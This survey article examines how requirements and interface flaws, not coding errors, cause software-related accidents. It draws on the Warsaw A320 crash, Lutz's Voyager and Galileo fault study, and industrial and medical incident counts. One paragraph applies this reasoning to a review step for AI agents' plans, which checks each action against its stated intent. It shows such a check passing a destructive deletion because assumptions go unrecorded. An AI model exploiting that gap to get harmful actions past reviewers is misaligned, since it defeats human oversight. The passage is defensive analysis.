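# Requirements and interface flaws as causes of software-related accidents

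## Requirements, interfaces and code

A software-related accident is a loss of life, property or mission in which a computer program's behaviour played a part. Programs now control aircraft brakes, radiotherapy beams and spacecraft engines, so engineers who investigate such losses have to ask at what stage of development dangerous mistakes are made. A line of research that usually starts from Robyn Lutz's 1993 study of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft attributes most of the danger to earlier decisions about what the software must do and what the equipment around it will supply, rather than to the coding errors that many people suspect first.

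The safety engineer Nancy Leveson claims in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that in most software-related accidents the software "operates exactly as specified". Jackson (1997) is more cautious in *The meaning of requirements*. He attributes the accidents with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, to relatively straightforward programming errors, and distinguishes them from cases in which the hardware works and the software satisfies its specification but the result is still a disaster. People dispute how many accidents are of each kind.

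The dispute matters in practice because testers and reviewers spend much of their time comparing programs with written requirements. If a program can meet its requirements exactly and still contribute to an aircraft running off the end of a runway, a successful comparison does not by itself show that the program is safe.

### The world and the machine

Jackson first separates the machine, which is the computer and the program that developers build, from the environment, which is the part of the world the machine acts on. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. A requirement is something that must be true in the environment, such as that the lift comes when somebody presses the button. The customer can state it without mentioning a computer. Pamela Zave later said that, for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

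A specification is narrower. It describes what the software must do at the boundary, using only signals the machine can sense or control. An example is "when the sensor at floor 2 turns on, switch the motor off". Programmers can check code against this without knowing anything about lifts.

Domain assumptions, which are beliefs about the hardware, the people and the surroundings, connect the two. Zave and Jackson distinguished them from requirements in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. The University of Waterloo's course page *Terminology*, which draws on the paper, gives their test: a domain assumption describes the world as it would be "without or in spite of the machine", while a requirement describes the world as we would like the machine to make it.

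Write W for the domain assumptions, S for the specification, R for the requirement and P for the program. (Jackson himself writes E, for environment, where others write W.) Two things then have to hold:

W, S ⊢ R

P satisfies S

The turnstile symbol means that R follows from W and S by deduction. Jackson insists on deduction because a bare claim that "if W and S, then R" would be another belief about the world and would need its own evidence. W should already contain everything that anyone needs to know about the environment. Axel van Lamsweerde adds in *From Worlds to Machines* that the statements must also be consistent with one another. Otherwise any requirement could be deduced from them, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion.

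Jackson's lift example illustrates the deduction. Suppose the sensor at a floor is on whenever the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inch above it, and a rising car coasts 8 inches after the motor stops. The specification requires the machine to stop the motor when the sensor turns on. The car is then 8.25 inches below the floor, so it coasts to a stop 0.25 inch below it. The designers used the coasting distance to choose this rule, and the program depends on that distance without storing or checking it.

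This arrangement can break in three places.

- The program can depart from a correct and understood specification. This is a coding fault. A programmer reads the wrong sensor, say, and the car sails past the floor.
- W and S can fail to deliver R, because an assumption is false or because the reasoning had a gap. Let the brake wear until the car coasts 11 inches, and it stops nearly 3 inches too high while the program does precisely what its specification demands.
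- R can be wrong, missing or misunderstood. If nobody wrote down that the doors must stay shut while the car moves, a flawless proof of everything else will not keep them shut.

An interface flaw is a kind of broken assumption, a mismatch between what one part provides and what the developers of another part assume it provides. Jackson points out that "machine" and "environment" are relative terms. To the people writing the core of an operating system, the rest of the same computer is environment, so each team's beliefs about its neighbours' components are also domain assumptions. Van Lamsweerde gives the example of an automatic handbrake whose controller releases the brake when the engine speed rises, on the assumption that the driver has pressed the accelerator. Starting the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so the brake may release when the driver doesn't intend to move, even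 though no component has failed.

The boundaries between these categories are blurred, which affects any count based on them. Faulk (1995), in *Software Requirements*, a tutorial for the US Naval Research Laboratory, observes that one level's "how" is the "what" for the level below it. For example, "Cut the motor when the sensor turns on" is an instruction to the programmer, but one of several possible solutions to the lift's designer. Faulk also lists how requirements errors arise: developers misunderstand what people need, fail to record or communicate it, or fail to keep later work, including code, consistent with it. On a broad reading of the last item, many coding faults would count as requirements errors.

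### Warsaw, 14 September 1993

Textbooks on requirements often cite the Lufthansa flight 2904 accident, and they tend to simplify it. The Airbus A320, flying from Frankfurt with 70 people on board, landed at Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airfield. Pilots who landed earlier had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind that can reduce an aircraft's lift close to the ground. Peter Ladkin explains in his notes to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* that pilots who expect windshear often carry extra speed as a reserve. If the aircraft doesn't lose that speed, it arrives fast and its wings keep producing lift.

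The Airbus A320 landed in Warsaw with a tailwind. The pilot had banked right to counter the crosswind, so the right main landing gear touched down first, 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left gear did not register contact until nine seconds and about 755 metres later. Until then, the aircraft's automatic logic blocked two of its three means of stopping. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) sets out the conditions for activating each one.

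| Device | Condition, once the crew has selected it |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (panels that cut the wings' lift) | Shock absorbers compressed on both main gears, which takes at least 6,300 kg on each; or wheel speed above 72 knots on both main gears |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main gears |
| Wheel brakes, in their primary mode | Wheel speed on both main gears above 0.8 of a reference speed that the brake computer calculates |

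(For the wheel brakes the same report elsewhere gives a plain 72 knots.)

The pilot tried the wheel brakes straight after the first contact, got no response and asked his colleague to help. The reverser levers were at full four seconds after that contact. The crew could not override the lock-out on the spoilers and reversers. When the left shock absorber finally compressed, the spoilers took two seconds to deploy fully, the wheel brakes began to work after about four, and the reversers reached full effect after five. The aircraft left the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. The instructor captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

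In terms of this relation, the requirement is that spoilers and reversers stay shut in the air and are available once the aircraft is on the runway. For the reversers, the specification is to deploy them on command when both shock absorbers are compressed. The assumption connecting the specification to the requirement is that an aircraft is on the runway exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed. This assumption contains two claims. The claim that compression means the aircraft is down held. The claim that an aircraft on the runway has both shock absorbers compressed failed for nine seconds, because the aircraft was fast, slightly banked and still partly supported by lift, and so did not put 6,300 kg on its left gear. For most of that time the right gear and the nose gear were both on the ground.

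One could reasonably argue that the aircraft had not properly landed, but the argument also exposes another weakness, because people can disagree about what "landed" means. Jackson warns against assuming that everyone can recognise what an everyday word refers to, and asks whether a cancelled flight is a flight. The designers had to define "landed" as something a sensor could report, and their definition served one half of the requirement better than the other.

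Van Lamsweerde focuses on a different signal, wheel rotation. He suggests that the accident might have come from the belief that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway, which is false when tyres skid on a film of water. The general lesson is right, but the conditions in the official report are more complicated. Wheel speed was only an alternative trigger for the spoilers, and it played no part in releasing the reversers. It is still relevant, because the spoilers stayed down at more than 150 knots, so the wheel-speed condition was evidently not met either. The investigators thought that the tyres had probably been skidding on water from the beginning of the rollout.

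The report attributes the Warsaw accident to more than software. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes. The tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit, the cockpit displays showed it, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing. The commission put second the design features that limited the use of the brakes, along with a manual that gave too little help in working out landing distances at increased speeds. The investigators asked Airbus to study an emergency override for the spoilers and reversers.

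It is harder to say how much the nine-second delay mattered. The investigators calculated that, at the average deceleration of the actual rollout (2.1 m/s²), the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway than it had. If it had decelerated at that rate from the first touch, at 170 knots, it would have stopped roughly 2,600 metres along the runway, with some to spare. The report does not make this claim, and the estimate is crude because spoilers and reversers need a few seconds to take effect. The excess speed also made the margin thin. Still, the estimate suggests that the delay was long enough to decide the outcome.

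### What a check can show

This section distinguishes errors, faults, failures and accidents. An error is a person's mistake, such as believing that a landed aircraft always rests on both main landing gear legs. A fault is the resulting defect in a document, design or program. A failure is an event in which a component stops doing what its specification requires, and an accident is the loss itself. Usage varies, and Lutz's "safety-related errors" are closer to faults in this sense. A failure may not cause an accident, since a lift whose sensor fails may simply stay parked. Leveson treats accidents that come from the interaction of components, none of which has failed, as a separate type. The braking logic at Warsaw fits that description. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and the spoilers and reversers deployed once the left shock absorber met the specified condition.

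This calls for both verification, which is checking whether the product meets its specification (whether P satisfies S), and validation, which is checking whether it meets the real need. NASA's software engineering handbook describes validation as confirming that "the right system is being produced". Validation covers R, W and the deduction that connects them with S. Verification can be very thorough, because specifications and programs are both written down and a computer can help to compare them, whereas validation requires information from outside the documents. Glinz (2021), in the lecture slides *Validating Requirements*, suggests asking whether the assumptions about the surroundings are reasonable, and whether the system's inputs and outputs correspond properly to things in the world.

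At Warsaw, the question would have been whether an aircraft can be rolling along a runway with less than 6,300 kg on one leg. Comparing the code with the table above, however thoroughly, would not have raised it. A successful comparison shows that the program satisfies S. Concluding that R is met also requires separate grounds for believing W, and R itself must be the right requirement.

The same division applies to a safeguard proposed for AI agents, systems in which an AI model plans a task and carries it out through software tools. The agent writes its plan as a list of steps, each with an action and a stated intent, and a person or another program reviews the steps before anything runs. A step check is a review limited to whether each step does what its stated intent says. The stated intent corresponds to S, the action to P, and what the user actually needs to R. Suppose one step deletes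 a folder named "old backups" and its stated intent is to free disk space by deleting that folder. The step passes because the action matches the intent. But the folder might hold the only surviving copy of the accounts. That is a question about W, which a step check covers only if the intent also records what the step assumes, as a contract between software components would.

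## Fault studies up to 1993: Voyager and Galileo

Engineers can count how often dangerous mistakes lie outside the code if someone has recorded the faults and how each one arose. Albert Endres published an early count, *An Analysis of Errors and Their Causes in System Programs*, in 1975, and other researchers added several more before the study of Voyager and Galileo appeared in 1993. Their figures for requirements and interfaces differ widely. Much of the difference comes from how each researcher defined the categories, so the definitions matter as much as the percentages.

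### Earlier counts

Endres had no separate category for interface faults, so his count gives no share for them. Perry and Stieg (1992) point this out in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, and say the same of two studies from 1979 and 1981. Victor Basili and Barry Perricone did use the category in their 1984 study of the development of a medium-sized system, and put 39% of the faults in it, more than in any other class. In papers of 1985 and 1987, Dewayne Perry and Michael Evangelist put the share at 68% for a large real-time system, meaning one that has to respond to outside events within set times.

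These researchers defined an interface fault as one involving something that a module (a separately written part of a program) relied on outside itself. Examples include passing a colleague's routine a distance in the wrong unit and misusing data that several modules share. The definition mostly concerns boundaries inside the software, but for a spacecraft, the boundary between the software and the valves, sensors and antennas it controls matters at least as much.

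Takeshi Nakajo and Hitoshi Kume came closer to that boundary in 1991, when they analysed about 700 errors from four commercial measurement and control products, two of which were firmware (software built into a device). Cramer (2022) sets out their chain of causes in *A case history analysis of software error cause-effect relationships*, a review with the same title as their paper. Bad management leaves a flaw in the way people work, which makes a human error likely. The error puts a fault in the program, and the fault makes the system fail. Nakajo and Kume traced errors back along this chain with a restricted form of fault tree analysis, a method in which engineers start from an unwanted event, ask what could have caused it, and then ask the same about each cause. They cross-tabulated neighbouring links to see which human errors tended to go with which faults.

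Of the four main patterns, two were misunderstandings of hardware and software interfaces, and two were misunderstandings of what the whole system or one of its modules was for. Nakajo and Kume also studied the effect of structured analysis and design, in which developers diagram the system's processes and the data flowing between them before writing code. This helped prevent the interface misunderstandings but not the others. That seems plausible, since diagramming what passes between two parts makes developers agree about the boundary, but they can still be wrong about what one of the parts is supposed to do. The evidence is weaker for causes early in the chain because, as Cramer notes, Nakajo and Kume could not trace causes that lay in individuals or in the working environment.

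Perry and Stieg give much more detail, and they found fewer requirements faults than design or coding faults. They studied one release of an AT&T system with more than a million lines of code. Whenever testers reported a problem, a tracking system opened a modification request, and the researchers later sent a questionnaire to the person who had closed it. Requirements accounted for only 4.9% of the requests, design for 10.6% and coding for 18.2%. Most of the remaining requests concerned the test laboratory, repeated an earlier report or turned out not to be faults. Counting only requirements, design and coding, the shares are about 15%, 31% and 54%.

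Coding was by far the largest source of faults, but Perry and Stieg also asked what had caused each design or coding fault. Respondents blamed missing or ambiguous requirements for 7.4% of these faults, and a missing or ambiguous design for another 35%. For the programmer, a design is a statement of what the code must do, which is Faulk's point that one level's "how" becomes the next level's "what". Bad requirements therefore account for about 7% of these faults if we count only the documents that the systems engineers wrote, and about 42% if we count whatever instructions the programmer was working from.

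Their interface share is just as sensitive to how faults are classified. Perry and Stieg sorted 22 types of fault into two groups and got 49% interface faults and 51% implementation faults, a division they call rough. The interface group includes error handling, resource allocation, badly designed data structures and race conditions, in which two processes use shared data in the wrong order. Moving all of these to the implementation group lowers the interface share to about 39%.

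One of their results does not depend much on the labels. Of the faults that respondents traced to an incomplete or omitted requirement, 80% were interface faults, compared with 45% of those traced to an ambiguous one. The missing information was mostly about parts of the system that other people were responsible for. Based on the time bands in the questionnaire, a fault that began with an omitted requirement took about seven days to fix on average, while a slip in the C language, such as typing one equals sign instead of two, took about two and a half.

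Perry and Stieg acknowledge weaknesses in the survey. About two-thirds of the questionnaires came back. Replies were voluntary and anonymous, management forbade checking them, and some respondents were recalling a repair they had made nine months earlier. The tracking system recorded nothing before testing began, so it missed faults that designers and programmers had already found and fixed.

For the study of accidents, the more important gap is that Perry and Stieg measured how hard each fault was to find and fix, but not how much harm it could do. Their totals count a misspelt message the same as a fault that brings the system down. Leveson had claimed in 1986 that most software-related accidents stem from errors in the specification. None of these counts could be used to test her claim, because a rare kind of fault can cause most of the accidents. Testing it requires separating the dangerous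 faults from the rest and comparing the causes of the two groups.

### Three questions about each error

Lutz (1993) set out to make that comparison in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*. An embedded computer is part of a larger machine and controls it. She used records from two projects of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory: Voyager, a pair of probes that left for the outer planets in 1977, and Galileo, which left for Jupiter in 1989. The records covered 387 software errors found during integration and system testing, when engineers join the separately built parts and run them together.

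Lutz called an error safety-related if its effects on the spacecraft could have been significant or catastrophic. Voyager had 87 of these errors and Galileo had 122, for a total of 209, or 54% of the 387. Both spacecraft were uncrewed, so "safety" here means the survival of the spacecraft and its mission. The proportion is high, perhaps because "significant" is a fairly low bar, or because software has little room for error on a spacecraft too far away to repair.

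She then asked three questions about each error. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), which summarizes her paper for software developers, calls this a "3 whys" process. The first answer is the program fault, what was wrong in the software. The second is the root cause, the human error that introduced the fault. The third is the process flaw, a way of working that made the human error more likely. These are the middle three links of Nakajo and Kume's chain.

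The answers can differ. Suppose, for example, that a program must switch off a heater when a fuel valve reaches 40 degrees, but in testing the heater is still on at 60.

- *Program fault:* the program compares the sensor's output with the number 40, although the output is not in degrees.
- *Root cause:* the programmer believed that the sensor reported degrees. It reports a raw count, which the hardware engineers convert with a table.
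- *Process flaw:* nobody was responsible for giving the programmers the table.

An analyst who stops at the first answer will record a wrong comparison in the code. One who continues to the third will record a failure of communication between two teams, and will ask which other tables the programmers never received. Both are right, so any percentage taken from such a study must be reported with the level at which the analyst counted.

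### From program faults to process flaws

At the first level, Lutz found few coding errors internal to one module. Nearly all the safety-related faults were of four other kinds.

| Kind of fault | What is wrong in the program | Main human error behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The software does something, but not what the functional requirements call for | Failure to recognise or understand a requirement |
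| Operating | A necessary operation is absent, often a check that incoming data are plausible | The same |
| Conditional | A condition or limit has the wrong value | The same |
| Interface | The software interacts wrongly with another component | Poor communication between teams |

(Functional requirements state what the software must do, as opposed to, say, how fast it must run.)

Behavioural faults were the largest group, making up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager (about 45) and 47% on Galileo (about 57), or about half of the 209 overall. With samples this small, a five-point gap could easily arise by chance, so it is no reason to look for a difference between the projects.

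Of the conditional faults Lutz found, 73% were safety-related, compared with 54% of all errors. This is probably because limits often determine when protective action begins. For example, if a spacecraft is supposed to shed less important electrical loads when the voltage drops below a certain value, a wrong value makes it shed them unnecessarily or fail to shed them when it must. Lutz concluded that a specification must give correct values for any data used in control decisions.

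The operating faults often occurred because the software accepted sensor readings without checking them. A program that doesn't check whether a reading is physically possible will act on the output of a broken sensor as if the sensor were working. Programmers tend to leave out such checks when no document requires them, and a document is unlikely to require them if its writer assumed the sensor would work.

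At the second level, Lutz traced the great majority of interface faults to miscommunication between a development team and outsiders, and rarely to miscommunication within a team. Often it was between the software developers and the systems engineers, who are responsible for how the whole craft fits together. For behavioural, operating and conditional faults, the main cause was that people had failed to recognise a requirement, either because they did not know of it or because they misunderstood it.

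The third level gives the reasons for the faults. The most common weakness behind interface faults was that nobody had properly identified or understood the interface. Hardware engineers had not documented how their equipment behaved, had too little contact with the programmers, or had not written or delivered interface specifications. The programmers filled the gaps with domain assumptions that nobody had checked with the engineers who knew the hardware.

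The most common weakness behind the other faults was a requirement that nobody had identified. Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the safety-related errors that involved recognising requirements. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to contribute to safety-related functional faults as to other functional faults.

Lutz cites Leveson's 1991 list of assumptions that are common in building control systems and often false. They include the assumptions that the specification is correct, that developers can realistically predict the conditions in which the software will run, including transients (brief disturbances such as a voltage spike), and that they can foresee every circumstance and specify the right behaviour for it. Nobody can fully document how a part behaves in conditions it has never been exposed to, so it would be unfair to blame all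 of these faults on carelessness.

The study's most valuable result is that safety-related errors tended to come from the requirements, while the 178 other errors more often came from inadequacies in the design phase. Both groups came from the same projects and the same stage of testing, so a peculiarity in the laboratory's record-keeping could explain the contrast only if it affected the two groups differently. Perry and Stieg's low figure for requirements doesn't contradict this result, because they counted every fault, whatever its effects, and classified each by the phase in which it was introduced.

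### When the software broke its written requirements

The largest category in Lutz's study is behavioural faults, in which the software departs from its functional requirements. In the notation of the world and the machine, this looks like P failing to satisfy S, which is what verification exists to find. Lutz's result therefore does not prove that dangerous software usually does exactly what its specification says.

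Lutz still attributes most of these faults to requirements because of her second question. Suppose a document says "close the valve if pressure stays high for three readings". The writer meant three readings in a row, but the programmer took it to mean any three readings since launch. The program doesn't do what the writer meant, but it does what the programmer intended. More careful programming would not have prevented the fault, because it came from a misunderstanding of what the software had to do.

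Misunderstood and missing requirements are both requirements flaws, but comparing a program with its requirements document can reveal only the first kind, because a missing requirement is not in the document. A second person who makes the comparison will find the error if they read the requirement correctly. The comparison will fail if the programmer who misread the requirement also writes the tests, because the tests will contain the same misreading. It may also fail if the requirement is ambiguous.

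The published shares don't show exactly how many errors were of each kind, because the levels overlap. A fault can be behavioural at the first level and still result from a requirement that nobody identified. For example, a programmer who isn't told what should happen when the antenna is already moving may well write code that does the wrong thing. The figure for missing requirements, "nearly half", also applies only to errors of recognition and not to all 209, so missing requirements of this kind caused fewer than about a hundred of the safety-related errors.

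If the behavioural faults followed the general pattern, a missing requirement was behind somewhat less than half of the 102. The other fifty or more, about a quarter of all the safety-related errors, broke a requirement that did exist in some form. This is a rough estimate, because Lutz did not test whether the behavioural faults followed the pattern, and the true number could be a good deal higher or lower. Even so, a careful comparison of the program with its documents should have been able to catch a substantial minority of the safety-related errors on these two spacecraft. People later reduced the study to the statement that 90% of such errors come from requirements, which leaves out the distinction between missing requirements and broken ones.

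The two kinds also call for different remedies. Clearer wording, conversation and an independent tester help when people misread a requirement. A requirement that nobody thought of isn't in the document, so engineers have to find it another way, such as hazard analysis. This method starts from a loss, such as a spacecraft that can no longer point its antenna at Earth, and works back to the conditions and commands that could cause it.

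### What the records cover

None of the 387 errors caused an accident. Engineers found them on the ground and had the chance to correct them, so according to the 2017 summary, one could fairly call the overall process effective. The study therefore describes the dangerous errors that testers caught, and the errors that remained in flight may have differed. Lutz and Carmen Mikulski later examined anomalies that occurred in operation.

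The records also begin at integration, after programmers had tested each module separately. That testing tends to remove coding errors, so the shares describe only the faults that remained.

Both projects belonged to one laboratory. Their figures agree well, although the missions launched twelve years apart, which suggests that the pattern was stable in that setting. The agreement is weaker evidence about makers of pacemakers or railway signals, whose teams divide the work differently. One would expect interfaces to cause trouble in spacecraft projects, because these depend on unusually close cooperation between hardware and software specialists working on equipment that exists in only one or two copies.

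The method may also overstate how many errors originate in the way people work. Anyone who looks for a process flaw behind every error will usually find one, because hardly any project documents everything or communicates enough. Perry and Stieg let their respondents give no underlying cause, and respondents did so for 20.5% of the design and coding faults. Perry and Stieg took this to mean that nothing lay behind the visible fault in those cases. A method that always looks for a process flaw leaves less room for such an answer. The comparison between safety-related errors and the others is more reliable, since the same method applied to both.

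### Recommendations and a checklist

Lutz's six closing recommendations apply to work that people do before the code exists or while it is changing, and none of them is mainly about better programming.

- Analysts should concentrate on the interfaces between the software and the rest of the system when they first study the problem.
- They should identify safety-critical hazards early in the analysis of requirements.
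- They should add formal specifications to the ones in ordinary language. A formal specification uses a notation with exact mathematical meaning, and the notation they choose should be able to express things like the timing of processes that run on separate computers.
- Managers should encourage informal communication between teams. Lutz wanted projects to divide up responsibility for the work without also dividing up the conversation about it.
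- Whoever changes a requirement should tell the developers and the testers, since a change that seems to touch one component often affects another one later.
- The requirements should call for defensive design: checks on input, handling of errors, protection against numbers too large for the computer to store, and defined behaviour in unexpected conditions.

Perry and Stieg asked developers how each design or coding fault could have been prevented. The most popular answer, at 24.5%, was an informal walk-through of the application, in which people talk through how its processes and data interact. Formal requirements accounted for 8.8% of answers and formal interface specifications for 7.2%. These shares probably understate the value of the formal methods, because developers tended to suggest them for the faults that took longest to fix.

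In 1994, Lutz and Yoko Ampo tested Lutz's advice on formal specification by applying it to the fault-protection software of a spacecraft still under development. This software detects problems and responds to them. *Experience report*, their account of the work, finds that formal specification and analysis can make requirements more accurate. It also explains that project teams hesitate to use these methods because engineers don't know the specification languages and the languages offer no pictures.

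A checklist requires less work from a project. Lutz (1993) presented this approach in *Targeting Safety-Related Errors During Software Requirements Analysis* at a software engineering symposium that December, and the *Publications* list on her website includes a 1996 journal version. Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues developed the underlying criteria for control systems in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, and Lutz put them into plain English.

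The first question is whether the requirements specify a response to out-of-range values for every input. The second is whether they specify what the software does when an expected input fails to arrive, including how long it waits and when it starts timing. A reviewer can apply these questions to each input in turn without knowing much about spacecraft. The questions also address the operating faults directly, because a program ends up without a plausibility check when nobody has answered the first one.

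A reviewer who asks these two questions can still miss a flaw, as the Warsaw landing shows. The signals from the A320's landing gear were in range and on time, and the aircraft's logic had a defined response to an uncompressed shock absorber, so the reviewer would have found both questions answered. The flaw was in how the designers interpreted the signal.

A later version of the checklist came closer to catching that kind of flaw. *Safety Analysis of Requirements for a Product Family* (Lutz, Helmer and colleagues, 1998) extended the checklist to four-variable models and applied it to the requirements for a family of commercial aircraft flight displays. A four-variable model lists the quantities in the world that a system must monitor, the quantities it must control, and the software's input and output data. It lists an aircraft's height separately from the number that the altimeter sends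 to the computer, so a reviewer can ask under what conditions the number stops matching the height.

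## Counting real incidents, 1994 to 2004

Lutz's 1993 study covered errors that engineers caught in testing. Other researchers counted events closer to real use, such as deaths, industrial incidents, product recalls and unexpected events in flight. Requirements account for 44% of the causes in one count and 4% in another. Much of the gap arises because the researchers counted different things and had very different amounts of information about each one.

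### Deaths

In *Computer-related accidental death* (1994), Donald MacKenzie asked how safe computer systems are and what an empirical survey of fatal accidents involving them should include. He first had to define each word of his title. "Related" is probably the hardest to define, since a computer can be present at an accident without contributing to it.

MacKenzie discussed the causes under three headings: physical causes, software error and human-computer interaction. The section on human-computer interaction covers medicine, the military, aviation, robots and other automated plant. No heading is specifically for requirements, so an accident like the one at Warsaw has no clear place. The braking logic did what its designers intended, so "software error" fits only if it includes a bad specification. "Human-computer interaction" also fits, because the crew selected reverse thrust and the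 aircraft's logic withheld it. Counting accidents under these headings therefore can't test Leveson's claim about specifications.

Deaths are also an awkward unit for studying causes, because one airliner crash can outweigh a hundred fatal accidents with factory robots, and a single event may therefore determine which cause ranks first. MacKenzie calls for systematic data collection and raises the problem of self-negating prophecies, which are predictions that lead people to prevent what was predicted. If engineers expect software to kill people, they may test it so thoroughly that it rarely does, in which case a low death count would not prove that they were wrong to worry.

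### Control systems in British industry

In 1995 the UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, published a guide to failures of industrial control systems. The second edition, HSE's *Out of control* (2003), has revised references and minor changes for new legislation and standards, but the same analysis of incidents. Citing the two editions as separate findings therefore counts the same incidents twice.

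The guide covers 34 incidents, 12 of them at length and 22 in summary. HSE sorted the primary causes by phase of the system's life, as Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002) explain in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. FMLink's news item for building managers, *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, gives each phase's share of the incidents, from which the number in each phase can be calculated.

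| Phase in which the primary cause arose | Share | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

(Seven out of 34 is closer to 21%, but the shares would then add up to 101%.)

Johnson and Holloway (2006), in *Questioning the Role of Requirements Engineering in the Causes of Safety-Critical Software Failures*, give a quite different split. They credit HSE's "Out of Control" project with finding that requirements issues accounted for 40% of incidents, hardware failures for 26%, "system use" for around 17%, software bugs for 11% and maintenance for 6%.

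One split uses categories such as "hardware failure" and "software bug", which describe what went wrong, whereas HSE's phases describe when somebody made the mistake. If a relay failed because nobody had specified how hot its cabinet would get, HSE's scheme would put the incident under specification, while the other scheme might well put it under hardware.

Relabelling the same 34 incidents wouldn't explain the difference, though, because 13 incidents would be 38% and 14 would be 41%, so no count gives 40%. The smallest total that produces all five of Johnson and Holloway's percentages is 35, divided into 14, 9, 6, 4 and 2. Their figures therefore probably describe a different or enlarged set of incidents. The origin of these figures is unclear, and 44% is the safer figure to quote for HSE's published analysis.

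HSE studied control systems, and its phases don't separate software from hardware, so even that figure is not a share of software-related accidents. But the same kind of mistake can occur in either. *Chapter 33. Control*, in O'Reilly's online edition of the casebook *What Went Wrong?*, opens with HSE's finding about specifications and then describes an alarm on a water supply used for firefighting, which sounded when the pressure fell so that people could make another supply available. Somebody shut off the supply by mistake, but the water trapped in the pipe stayed under pressure and the alarm stayed silent. The requirement was to detect that the supply was unavailable, while the specification was to detect low pressure. The alarm worked, but like the landing gear at Warsaw it relied on a false assumption, in this case that an unavailable supply always has low pressure.

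FMLink concludes that about three-fifths of all control-system failures are already in the system before it starts operating. The shares for specification, design and installation add up to 65%. Extending this to all failures is harder to defend, because HSE wrote the guide to raise awareness and used case studies in which people could have prevented obvious defects. Such a selection may well include more bad specifications than a random sample would, since a bad specification makes a clear lesson. Even if the 34 incidents had been a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the specification share would be about 29% to 61%.

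HSE planned a successor to the guide that would cover more incidents, and Bowell and colleagues describe the preparations. They warn that an engineer and a usability expert might assign different causes to the same incident, and that both might be right. They also advise against concentrating on large accidents, which organisations notice and treat specially. They prefer to test a classification on typical events.

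### Medical device recalls

Wallace and Kuhn's American study, *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, got nearly the opposite result. They used Food and Drug Administration records of devices, such as insulin pumps, pacemakers and ultrasound machines, that manufacturers voluntarily recalled between 1983 and 1997. Software problems led to 383 recalls, and the records contained enough information to classify the fault in 342 of them.

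| Class of fault | Share of 342 recalls |
|---|---|
| Logic | 43% |
| Calculation | 24% |
| Effects of a change that nobody had examined | 6% |
| Data | 5% |
| Requirements | 4% |
| Interface | 2% |
| Seven other classes | 16% |

None of these failures caused a death or serious injury, and some were found during final testing or installation, before any patient was involved. Wallace and Kuhn lacked the information to estimate what would have happened if the devices had stayed in service, so, unlike Lutz, they couldn't separate dangerous faults from harmless ones.

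The 4% for requirements is a minimum. Wallace and Kuhn had only the manufacturers' brief descriptions of each problem and its cause, many of which amounted to "software error", and no way to ask for more. They give the example of a device that responds wrongly when two readings reach their limits at the same moment. The cause could have been a missing requirement, an oversight in the design or a mistake in the code. They classified most such cases as logic faults, which is how the problem appeared when the device failed.

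One recall concerned a device that came back in the "off" state after a power cut and gave the operator false information. The recall record does not show whether a programmer forgot to restore the earlier state or a document specified this behaviour.

Wallace and Kuhn acknowledge that faults in the logic, calculation and omission classes may begin in the requirements. If all of them did, the share for requirements would be 74% rather than 4%. The real figure must lie between the two, and that range is too wide to support or contradict the finding from Voyager and Galileo.

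The 2% figure for interfaces has a similar problem. Wallace and Kuhn classified errors in units as data or calculation faults, and software that was incompatible with other components as a configuration management fault (a failure to keep track of which versions belong together). Many of these would be interface faults under Perry and Stieg's broad definition. In Lutz's terms, Wallace and Kuhn could usually identify the program fault, but seldom the human error and the way of working behind it.

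The study's most useful result for testing is that a single condition or a pair was enough to trigger the failure in 106 of the 109 recalls described in enough detail to tell. For example, one ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and the total flow was below 2.2 litres per minute. A device with 20 inputs and 10 settings for each has 10²⁰ possible combinations, far too many to test, but about 180 well-chosen tests can include every pair of settings.

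Pair testing can expose some missing requirements as well as coding faults, because anyone can recognise an obvious failure such as a stopped ventilator. It works less well when the wrong behaviour looks normal, such as a plausible but incorrect dose rate on a screen.

### Critical anomalies after launch

Lutz studied spacecraft again, with Inés Carmen Mikulski, a colleague at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, to find out what went wrong after launch. *Operational anomalies as a cause of safety-critical requirements evolution* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2002) covers seven spacecraft launched between 1989 and 1999: Galileo, Mars Global Surveyor, Cassini/Huygens, Deep Space 1, Mars Climate Orbiter, Mars Polar Lander and Stardust.

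Lutz and Mikulski drew their evidence from the laboratory's "incident/surprise/anomaly" reports. An operator writes one whenever the system behaves unexpectedly, so a report can describe a fault, a near miss or correct behaviour that nobody had anticipated. They used the 189 reports that the projects had ranked as most critical.

They classified each report with an adapted form of Orthogonal Defect Classification, a method that Ram Chillarege and his colleagues had developed at IBM. It records four things about an anomaly:

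- *Activity:* what people were doing when it occurred, such as system testing or flight operations.
- *Trigger:* the condition that brought it out, such as an interaction between hardware and software.
- *Target:* what people fixed in response, such as the flight software or the documentation.
- *Type:* the kind of fix, such as a new procedure or a changed algorithm.

Both researchers classified every report separately and then resolved their disagreements. The target and type describe the repair, which doesn't reliably indicate the cause.

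Of the 189 reports, 44 concerned the onboard software. The other 145 led to changes elsewhere, for example in ground software, procedures or documentation.

| Response in the flight software | Reports |
|---|---|
| Code fix only | 15 |
| New requirement | 11 |
| Fix to the design logic | 9 |
| Correction of an earlier software patch | 2 |
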